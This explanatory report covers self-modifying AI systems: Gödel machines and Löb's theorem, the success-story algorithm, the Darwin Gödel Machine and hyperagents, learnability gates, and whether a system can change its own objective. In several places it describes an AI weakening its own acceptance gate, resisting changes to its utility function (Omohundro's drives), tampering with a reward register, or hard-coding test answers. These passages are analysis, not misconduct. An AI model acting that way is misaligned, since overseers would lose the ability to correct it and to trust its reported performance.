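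Finding a proof can also take too long. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the search time that depends on its probability, and a technique n bits long can have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A 20-bit technique, which is shorter than three characters of ordinary text, then gets about a millionth of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes about a billion steps. For a 100-bit technique that also needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10³³ steps, or 40 million years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second.

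In Schmidhuber's terms, this searcher still has an optimal order of complexity, because that measure ignores constant factors, however large. He hopes that the machine will reduce these factors by rewriting its own searcher. But the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its own speed. He therefore ends by asking which useful theorems the designers should supply as axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Better theorem provers would help with the search, but the designers couldn't use them to find out which assumptions about the environment are true.

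There is no well-documented case of a Gödel machine that proved a target theorem about its whole future and then rewrote itself on that basis. The technology blog StorageMojo calls Gödel machines a standard part of the AI toolset, but the passage it quotes, from the abstract of *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* by Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, explains what a Gödel machine is and doesn't show that anyone uses one.

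### Can the machine rely on a rewritten proof searcher?

Suppose the candidate rewrite replaces the proof searcher with a faster one. Most of the benefit would come from later rewrites that the new searcher finds sooner. The machine can't inspect those rewrites yet, so it needs a general argument that they will be good. The new searcher will install a rewrite only after proving that it is useful, but this shows that the rewrite is good only if whatever the searcher proves is true. A machine can't generally prove that about its own proof system.

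The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system T of the kind the Gödel machine uses, and to any statement φ:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

So T can prove that its own proofs of φ are reliable only if it can already prove φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add "not φ" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove φ, which is equivalent to proving that adding "not φ" to T produces no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

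In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied what this means for agents that build other agents. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves building very similar agents with similar goals, which produces a repeating pattern.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simplified model of the problem. Their agent has a safe fallback action. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust may suggest another action, but it must supply a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The suggested action might be to become a successor with the same design, which will either use its own fallback or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. The agent can conclude that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback only if the agent can prove that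 the successor's proofs are true.

If the agent and its successor use the same formal system, Löb's theorem gives that assumption an absurd consequence. The agent could prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. Standard set theory avoids this result because it doesn't contain the assumption, but then the agent can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this failure the Löbian obstacle, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

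Fallenstein and Soares raise two objections to the Gödel machine. The first is that it can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same axioms. It could rewrite itself into a machine with a weaker proof system, but that seems undesirable. The second concerns the option to continue searching, which the target theorem compares with rewriting. The machine can't prove that its present proof system is consistent either. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so it might by accident approve the best possible policy. They conclude that the machine can't prove that any action is strictly better than continuing to search.

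The second objection seems too broad. In the example with rewrite A, the axioms implied that no program could earn more than 2 units per step. That limit holds even if the searcher is inconsistent and approves the best possible policy by accident, so A still beats continuing to search. The first objection doesn't apply to A either, because A deletes the proof searcher and leaves no later proofs to rely on. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't rule out every rewrite a Gödel machine could make, but few realistic environments have such a limit.

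The first objection has more force against rewrites that keep a proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time the change takes. That seems to depend on how the machine uses the time it saves. Suppose the searcher keeps to its old timetable and gives the saved time to the problem solver. If this doesn't change what the searcher finds, the same later rewrites happen at the same times, and the machine only has to prove that it earns more reward between them. But recursive self-improvement depends on using the saved time to install later rewrites sooner. The machine then has to prove that sooner is better, which depends on whether those rewrites are good. Löb's theorem blocks the most natural general argument that they are, so the machine would need a more specific one.

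An agent that gets around the Löbian obstacle by simply assuming that future proofs are correct can make bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses standard set theory from relying on its future self in this way, so it presses the button now.

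One partial solution uses a ladder of formal systems, each of which can prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can approve a successor on the sixth, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom, and this argument can't justify further rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares consider another result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove the next one reliable for a restricted class of statements, so the rewrites never have to stop. The class includes statements such as "the AI never destroys the world" if a computer could check, for any given time, whether it has done so by then. They sketch how to fit a sum of discounted rewards into this form, but regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

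Another approach replaces certainty with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, was still subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

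### Accepting changes on the evidence of experience

In the 1990s, before he proposed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked with colleagues on the success-story algorithm, which needs no proofs. It lets a learner modify itself first and evaluates the results afterwards. The learner's policy is self-modifying, so the parts that control its behaviour also control how it changes itself. From time to time, the algorithm compares the reward per step since each surviving modification and undoes modifications that haven't led to a lasting increase in that rate.

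To pass the check, these averages must keep rising:

average since the start < average since the first surviving change < average since the second < …

If they don't, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and checks again, until the remaining averages rise or no changes are left.

Suppose a learner makes change A at step 100, when its total reward is 10, and change B at step 200, when the total is 30. The first check comes at step 300, when the total is 60. The learner makes change C immediately afterwards. Each average is the reward earned since a change divided by the number of steps since then:

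| Check at step | Total reward | Since start | Since A | Since B | Since C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.300 | – | A and B stay |
| 400 | 84 | 0.210 | 0.247 | 0.270 | 0.240 | The algorithm undoes C |
| 500 | 88 | 0.176 | 0.195 | 0.193 | – | The algorithm undoes B |

At step 400, the average since C is higher than the average over the learner's whole life but lower than the average since B, so C fails. No change is ever permanently accepted. B has passed two checks, but it fails at step 500.

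The last row also shows that the algorithm can't distinguish a bad change from a bad environment, because it never observes what would have happened without B. Between steps 400 and 500 the learner earned only 4 units, although it had earned 30 between steps 200 and 300 with the same two changes in place. Perhaps the environment became harder, in which case B may still have been useful.

Which changes survive also depends on when the checks happen. Suppose there had been no check at step 400, C had stayed in place, and the total had reached 130 by step 500. The four averages would then have been 0.26, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.35, and all three changes would have survived. C may have needed more than 100 steps to improve results. Schmidhuber explains that the learner's own policy helps determine when the checks happen, so a learner could in principle learn to give its changes more time. It could also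 delay a check that a bad change would fail.

Like the Gödel machine, the algorithm gives earlier changes credit for the later ones they made possible. The average since A includes everything the learner earned after B. If A made the learner better at modifying itself, and this led to B, then B's success helps keep A in place. A test that measured each change only until the next one would leave out this later benefit.

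Schmidhuber reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe, with far more possible states than most tasks in the literature of the time. He still regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, because measured success doesn't show that a modification was the best one available. He also argues that testing by experience is impractical for a learner with only one life, since fully trying a single strategy would take that whole life. A proof can predict the result without a trial. The success-story algorithm avoids the need for a full trial by judging changes provisionally, but it can undo a bad change only after the learner has experienced the consequences, so it can't reverse a change that destroys the learner.

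Unlike the Gödel machine, the success-story algorithm doesn't let the learner change its acceptance test. The learner can influence when the checks happen, but it can't change the comparison of average rewards that people wrote. If it could, it could make every change pass, and measured reward would no longer constrain it. Many later coding agents also rely on measured performance, usually on a benchmark their designers chose.

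The two methods can be combined. Schmidhuber suggests using the older learners as the initial problem solver of a Gödel machine. The machine could then improve by trial and error from the start, while its proof searcher looked for a rewrite it could justify in advance. If the searcher never found one, the machine would still have everything it had learned from experience, though the search would have used some of its computing time.

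## What happens when a system changes its architecture or its code?

When an AI system is reported to have redesigned itself, it has usually changed its scaffold, the program around the language model, rather than the network. "Architecture" can refer to both. Wang and colleagues divide self-modification into five axes and put the depth of a network on the same axis as the division of an agent into planner and verifier.

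Changing a system's architecture is very different in practice from changing its code, because trained weights only work in the network they belong to. Adding a bias term to the toy model is easy because, if b starts at 0, the larger model makes the same predictions as before and can continue learning from there. Replacing the mechanism a language model uses to combine words usually leaves no such starting point, so someone has to train the new network before anyone knows whether it is better. An edited scaffold runs immediately on the old weights, and restoring the old file undoes a bad edit. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

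### Searching for better networks

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's structure. A designer specifies a set of candidate structures, and a program trains some of them, measures how well each performs and uses the results to decide which to try next. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning for this search, and two 2019 papers by other groups, one using evolution and the other gradient descent.

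For the toy model, the set might contain two structures, one with a bias term and one without. The search could choose between them but could not produce a structure that squares the input, because neither does. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) describes this limit in real searches, which traditionally combined operations from a fixed list. Its own system searches for new versions of the block that is repeated many times in a language model. The system writes each block as code and breaks it down into a tree of smaller units. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and a set of variations around it, which a conventional search then explores.

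In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-Arch, a system in which language-model agents carry out the whole research cycle. The agents propose an architecture, run an experiment, analyse the result and use the analysis in later rounds. Xu and colleagues applied the system to linear attention, the family of designs that includes DeltaNet. It ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that they call state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet was nearly three times that of Mamba2, which human researchers designed.

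That ratio doesn't show how large the improvement was. If Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by half a percentage point, three times that would be only one and a half points. Choosing the best of many results also makes the winner look better than it is. If all 1,773 designs were equally good and each score contained some independent random error, the top score would still lie more than three standard deviations above the average. A lead of that kind is therefore evidence of a better design only once the design has repeated it in new training runs.

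It is also doubtful whether ASI-Arch modifies itself. It changes the architecture of the networks it produces, but not that of the language models that run the search. To make it do so, someone would have to train a full language model with one of the new architectures and use it to run the search. That is possible in principle, but each round of self-modification would then require training a language model.

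### A coding agent that edits its own program

Programs that edit their own code are older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s that stored its problem-solving rules as code it could modify and test. Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires and instead tested each rewrite on a benchmark of programming tasks. Their system starts from a single coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model with frozen weights. They deliberately kept this agent simple, giving it one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The file tool could only display or overwrite a whole file at once.

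Each round begins by choosing a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours agents that solve more tasks, and the second favours agents that have produced few successors. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
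|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 45% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 53% |
| C | 20% | 9 | 0.005 | 2% |

B is the most likely parent, although A solves many more tasks, because nobody has yet tried building on B.

A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent implements the request in its own code, producing a child. The prompt for o1 also includes the official tests for the failed task, so o1 could in principle have suggested edits that hard-code answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

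The program tests the child on 10 tasks and, if the child can still edit code, on 50 more. The strongest agents on SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, are tested on another 140. The archive accepts every child that runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent, so the benchmark score mostly determines how many descendants an agent will have. Accepting lower-scoring children helped on SWE-bench, where two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

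### How much of the gain came from self-modification?

On SWE-bench, where agents repair reported faults in real Python projects, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits gave the agent finer control over files, such as viewing selected lines and replacing a single piece of text. They also made the agent try a task several times and use another call to a language model to pick the best attempt.

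Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. In one version, the original agent wrote every edit, so improvements in the children never affected how later children came about. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. A third always chose the highest scorer as the parent. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
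|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the original agent made all the edits, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, roughly 60% of the full gain on each. Letting improved agents do the editing added the remaining 11 and 10 points. The archive mattered more, since the system barely improved without it. When there is no archive, a bad edit carries over into every later version.

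The extra 10 or 11 points are limited evidence that the changed agents were better at changing themselves. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version with a fixed editor produced the same number of agents for about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report that its progress tapered off early, so more rounds might not have closed the gap. They also found that 51.3% of child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% with the fixed editor. But the share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did modify themselves, so self-modification alone didn't produce more reliable edits.

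The edits sometimes worked with other language models. The system had evolved its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, transferred poorly, beating the first agent by only 1.2 or 1.3 points with the same two Claude models. Some edits seem to make up for a particular model's weaknesses, and they help less with models that don't have those weaknesses.

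Everything else stayed fixed, including the language model's weights, the benchmark, the rules of the archive and the instructions for o1. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that change their own weights by rewriting their training scripts, but they leave this to future work because of the computation it would take.

### Opening the procedure that proposes edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because it selects agents for programming ability, and editing its own code is a programming task. Selecting agents for writing poetry would not favor those that are better at editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this dependence. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the assigned task, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit its own code, and it decides what to improve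 without instructions from a fixed diagnostic step.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does the tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Code that carries out edits | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed |

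On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system. They rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, where the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. The more interesting tests were outside programming. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function, which a separate program then used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. These are median scores from five runs on the test tasks:

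| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system clearly beat the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. Its lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant, so automatic changes to the procedure matched human ones. The initial agent's zeros on paper review also exaggerate the contrast, because its answers were in the wrong format and part of the improvement came from fixing the format.

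Zhang and colleagues found that some meta agents had added code to themselves to record scores across generations and detect trends. Others kept a memory of what had worked and why. In one entry, a meta agent wrote that a recent version accepted 94% of papers and had become less accurate, blamed an overcorrection in the previous edit, and planned stricter grounds for rejection. These additions change the learning rule, as this report uses the term, because they affect how the program makes every later edit.

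A separate experiment isolated this level in the way the restart test requires. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They carried over the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, and then kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds:

| Carried over from earlier runs | Gain in test score |
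|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Reviewing papers had improved the editing procedure, and the improvement carried over to a different subject. The initial agent again scored zero because of its output format, so we can't attribute the whole 0.62 to better grading.

It is unclear whether such gains compound. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could also change, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The transferred agents had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with a frozen meta agent, so four times as many rounds with further self-modification added only 0.010. The better procedure helped them improve sooner but hardly raised their final score. A human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test. Zhang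 and colleagues say the results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Which changes enlarge what a system can learn?

A system that chooses among versions of itself can choose one that did well on the test only by luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 24 points higher than the first agent. On the whole benchmark, which consists mostly of other tasks, it scored 16.5 points higher, about a third less. Wang and colleagues ask when self-modification makes this problem so severe that nothing can be guaranteed about performance on new data.

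The answer depends on how rich the system's set of possible predictors is. One measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that predictors in the set can label in every possible combination of plus and minus.

Wang and colleagues' polynomial learner predicts plus or minus according to the sign of its polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which changes sign at most once. It can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points plus, minus, plus, so its VC dimension is 2. A parabola can change sign twice, so it can label three points in all eight ways. In general, degree d gives a VC dimension of d + 1.

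If we label ten points by tossing a coin, some polynomial of degree 9 will fit all the labels, but this perfect fit doesn't help us predict the label of an eleventh point. A straight line that fits ten points is much better evidence of a real pattern, because a straight line can't fit most labellings.

The guarantee at stake is called PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". A set of predictors has this property if some number of examples is always enough for a learner to come close to the best predictor in the set with high probability. The number may depend on how close and how probable, but it must suffice for every possible distribution of the data. For a set with VC dimension K, the number grows roughly as

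(K + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where ε is the permitted distance from the best predictor and δ the permitted chance of failure.

A self-modifying learner can change its set of predictors, so Wang and colleagues apply this classical result to the union of all the sets it could reach through edits that its own rule would approve. By their theorem, the guarantee still holds if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is K, the formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient whichever of these edits the learner makes. If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger collection of points that the union can label in every possible way. The examples then don't constrain the labels of the remaining points, so the learner will fail on some distribution.

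Limiting each set separately isn't enough. In an infinite sequence of sets with one predictor each, every set has a VC dimension of 0, because a single predictor can't give even one point both labels. But a learner that can move freely between the sets can choose any predictor in the sequence, and together the predictors may be able to label any number of points in every possible way.

For the polynomial learner, switching optimizers leaves the set of predictors unchanged, so only raising the degree can threaten the guarantee. If the degree has a fixed maximum, the guarantee survives. If the learner may raise the degree whenever this improves its fit to the data, the union of the predictor sets it can reach may have no limit on its VC dimension. Wang and colleagues prove that the VC dimension will grow without limit if some edit can always raise it without worsening the fit and the learner's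 rule for approving edits also gives a bonus for capacity. Without that bonus, unlimited growth is possible but not certain.

The same reasoning covers all five of their axes:

| What changes | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Update rule | None on the set of predictors |
| Representation | Can enlarge the set directly |
| Architecture | Matters through the set it makes available |
| Computing substrate | None between general-purpose computers, but too little memory can prevent learning |
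| Scheduler that approves edits | Determines which sets the learner can reach |

When memory is limited, a small VC dimension doesn't always make a set of rules learnable. For example, the rules "x is at least k", with one rule for every whole number k, have a VC dimension of only 1. But a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't distinguish all the values of k, because there are more values than states.

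The update rule matters too, although no optimizer can make a set with infinite VC dimension learnable. For gradient descent on smooth losses, Wang and colleagues bound the expected gap between training error and true error with a formula that depends on M, the sum of the step sizes. With 1,000 examples and the formula's constants set to 1, the bound is 2Me^M/1000. This is about 0.005 for M = 1 but about 1.5 for M = 5, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. They also assume that replacing one training example wouldn't change the step sizes, so the bound doesn't cover a learner that tunes them closely to its training data.

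### Two gates and a limit on the number of edits

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance test with two conditions. The capacity gate requires the new set of predictors to lie within a larger set that people fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. The validation gate compares the old and new versions on separate data that the learner did not train on:

new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2ε + τ)

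Here ε is a bound on how far the measured error of any permitted predictor is likely to be from its true error, and τ (tau) is an extra margin. The gate requires twice ε because each of the two measurements may be off by as much as ε. Suppose ε is 0.01, τ is 0.02 and the old version has a measured error of 0.30. The new version's measured error must then be 0.26 or less. In the worst case, the old version's true error is 0.29 and the new one's is 0.27, so the true error falls by 0.02.

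If every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, the number of accepted edits has a limit:

accepted edits ≤ (initial error − lowest possible error) / τ

The lowest possible error, or floor, is that of the best predictor within the capacity cap. With an initial error of 0.30, a floor of 0.10 and a margin of 0.02, at most 0.20/0.02 = 10 edits can pass. A margin of 0.005 would allow up to 40. This kind of self-improvement therefore always ends under a fixed cap, and it may end well above the floor if no available edit improves the error by enough. People can lower the floor by raising the cap, but a higher cap needs more data to keep ε small.

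The same validation data can be used for any number of edits, as long as people fixed the cap, the permitted set and the margin before looking at the data. This works because ε covers every permitted predictor at once, including those the learner hasn't tried yet.

### How far is this from language-model agents?

The guarantees assume that all examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, that the validation data are independent of the training data, and that the learner finds the predictor in its current set that performs best on the training data. The analysis covers changes to one axis at a time. A system that changes several axes together needs a single cap on everything those changes can reach in combination.

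Coding agents fit these assumptions badly. They edit prompts, tools, memory and workflow together, and their tasks involve many steps. People choose the benchmarks instead of drawing them at random from the work the agent will later do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of many language models, so its tasks aren't independent of the weights. These agents also have no procedure that finds the best possible program.

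Capping the capacity of code is easy, but the cap isn't much use. Labelling k points in every way takes 2^k different predictors, so a finite set of predictors can't have a VC dimension above the base-2 logarithm of its size. If we limit an agent's program to 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, and treat the frozen language model as a fixed function that the program calls, the VC dimension is at most about 80,000. The theorem's condition holds, as it does for any program on a computer with limited storage. But with ε at 0.1 and the constant set to 1, the formula requires about 8 million examples. For real systems, it therefore matters whether capacity is small compared with the available data, not just whether it is finite.

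The validation gate would also be far too strict at the size of present experiments. With a cap of only 10, a 5% chance of failure, the 200 tasks that the strongest SWE-bench agents faced and the constant again set to 1, ε is about 0.25. An edit would then have to improve the measured score by more than 50 percentage points, so even the Darwin Gödel Machine's total gain of 30 points would fail. Comparing two particular agents is much easier, since the standard error of one agent's score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points. The gate is stricter because it has to cover every predictor the learner might reach, under the worst possible distribution.

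Real tasks are seldom the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such bounds predict. The evolved SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. A self-modifying agent may therefore still succeed on new tasks without the guarantee, but its success has to be checked on them each time.

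Some current agents use a looser validation gate. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, in which a fixed meta agent edits an agent's stored skills, its format for tracking progress, its rule for retrieving skills and its checks that a step is complete. A fixed gate accepts an edit if the edit repairs the failed tasks and doesn't lower performance on a held-out set. On simulated retail customer-service tasks, this raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 72.4% to 87.9% without changing its weights. But the two-gate guarantee doesn't apply, because the gate only requires that held-out performance not fall, rather than improve by a set margin, and it doesn't limit capacity.

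### Who guards the gates?

The two gates work only as long as the system can't weaken them. If an edit would lower the true error by 0.015 and the margin is 0.02, the gate rejects it. A system that can edit the gate could lower the margin to 0.01 and accept the edit, which would be a real improvement. Raising the capacity cap to admit a useful new tool could look as reasonable. But a higher cap makes the old ε too small, so edits that make the system worse may later pass. Wang and colleagues note that an agent pursuing its own utility may come under pressure to relax the rule that protects its learning.

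Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the cap on what the system can reach. The last option allows more self-modification, but whatever checks the changes to the gate then needs protection too. They don't claim to have solved this regress.

In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite how they proposed edits, but not how the program scored them or chose parents. In preliminary experiments, the agents could also change how parents were chosen. The researchers say that fixed rules make the system safer and more stable, but they also list them among its limitations, because agents can't improve a scoring rule they can't change.

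## Can a system change its own objective?

A hyperagent that rewrote its scoring rule, or a SEAL model that rewrote the answer key people gave it, would be changing its objective. But "the objective" can refer to several things, and one can change while the others stay the same.

### Four changes that can look the same

Suppose a program summarizes news articles, and its designers' final objective is for readers to understand the articles. Testing readers after each summary would be slow, so the designers train the program on a proxy reward, a quicker measure that they hope tracks the final objective. Their first proxy is the number of names and dates in the summary.

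The program writes two summaries of one article. Summary A is short, and its readers correctly answer 8 out of 10 questions about the article. Summary B is long and full of names, and the proxy scores it higher even though its readers correctly answer only 6.

A change to the proxy reward might replace the count with scores from a language model judge with written instructions to award up to five points for how well a reader would understand the article. Training would then use a different measure for the same purpose.

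The judge can also change while its instructions stay the same. For example, it might first give A three points and B four because it scores long texts too generously. Further training could then adjust its weights until it gives A four points and B three.

Changing the final objective is more drastic. If the program makes time spent on the page its goal, B ranks first because it takes longer to read, and its poor quiz results no longer count against it.

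Finally, the program can drift without anyone editing the reward, the judge or the instructions. If it trains for months against the judge that overrates length, its summaries may become longer and less clear, although nobody chose length as a goal.

| What happens | What is different afterwards | Do poor quiz results still count against a summary? |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy reward | What training measures | Yes |
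| New judge | How well it applies the same instructions | Yes |
| New final objective | What the measures are for | No |
| Drift | Behaviour | Yes, but training doesn't measure them |

Whether replacing the count of names changes the system's final objective depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the program, and nothing in the program represents readers' understanding, then the count is its highest standard and replacing it changes the final objective, although the designers would see only a change of proxy.

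### Which standard approves a new one?

Suppose the program can edit its final objective and proposes replacing reader understanding with time on the page. It might approve the change because tests show that readers who stay longer understand more. In that case it used the old objective to decide, and time on the page is only a new proxy for understanding. Or it might approve the change because longer visits bring in more advertising revenue. Then revenue was the real criterion and already outranked understanding.

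Koch calls this problem the evaluative lock. If the old criterion authorizes its own replacement, the change is valid only by the old criterion. If another criterion authorizes it, one has to say what that criterion is and how it relates to the old one. The Gödel machine is explicitly an example of the first case, since any new utility function must be provably better according to the old one.

Small changes can add up even when the current criterion approves each one. Suppose each criterion approves any successor that agrees with it on at least 95 of 100 test cases. After ten changes, the latest criterion could disagree with the first on 50 cases. A criterion that took later changes into account would have a reason to reject the first change.

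Koch describes three ways a criterion might nevertheless change. One is that the environment can alter it without any explicit decision, as when a program keeps adjusting its standard to match what readers click on. This drift in the criterion avoids the lock because nothing approves the change.

A system can also use its current criterion to commit itself to an experience that will change that criterion in ways the system can't predict. Koch models this on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent.

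The last way is available only to systems that can be copied. The system installs the new criterion in an isolated copy and observes what the copy does. This gives it better evidence about the new criterion, but it still judges the results by its present one.

Koch's table of examples has the entry "No uncontroversial current example" for artificial systems that revise their own evaluation criterion. Designers often change a model's reward or train it on people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Koch counts these as changes from outside or under a higher criterion that stays fixed. In humans, psychotherapy and changes of preference are suggestive, but Koch doesn't think any of them demonstrates that a person has deliberately revised an ultimate criterion.

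### Why a goal-directed system might protect its objective

A system able to change its objective might have good reason not to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

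The argument assumes a system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal. One such action is changing its own software, which affects everything it does afterwards. If the change alters the goal, later versions will work towards something else and will usually achieve less of the present goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and accepts a malicious suggestion to adopt the goal of burning them, which is about the worst change it could make by its original standard.

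Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. Storing the function might take so many resources that the system gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. A system in a conflict might deter an opponent by adding a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the system itself, and letting the opponent see that desire, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. In the second and third cases, the edit rates highly under the old utility function because of its consequences, so these cases fit Koch's analysis too.

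The argument doesn't protect a system from a badly stated goal. Omohundro describes a chess program whose utility is the number in a register that counts its wins. The program can maximize that number by changing the register directly instead of playing chess. This doesn't change its objective, which was always the number in the register. Its designers had mistaken that proxy for the final objective. Omohundro proposes defining utility in terms of what should happen in the world, which is much easier for chess than for most things people want.

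### Three ways to value a future with a different objective

Omohundro's argument assumes that the system predicts how an edit will change its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens without these assumptions. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent calculates the value of an action as

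value = expected (utility of the next outcome + γ × value of what follows)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight. The formula leaves open which utility function scores the outcomes and whose choices determine what follows. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they settle this:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have by then.
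- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function and assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function but predicts what its modified self would do.

Suppose the summarizing program is about to write ten summaries and can first take one of two actions. "Keep" leaves its utility function alone. "Edit" replaces it with a function that gives every outcome the maximum utility of 1. The best summary the program can write is worth 0.8 by the original function, and a blank page is worth 0. After the edit, all pages are equally good by the new function, so suppose the program hands in blank ones. Without discounting, the totals are:

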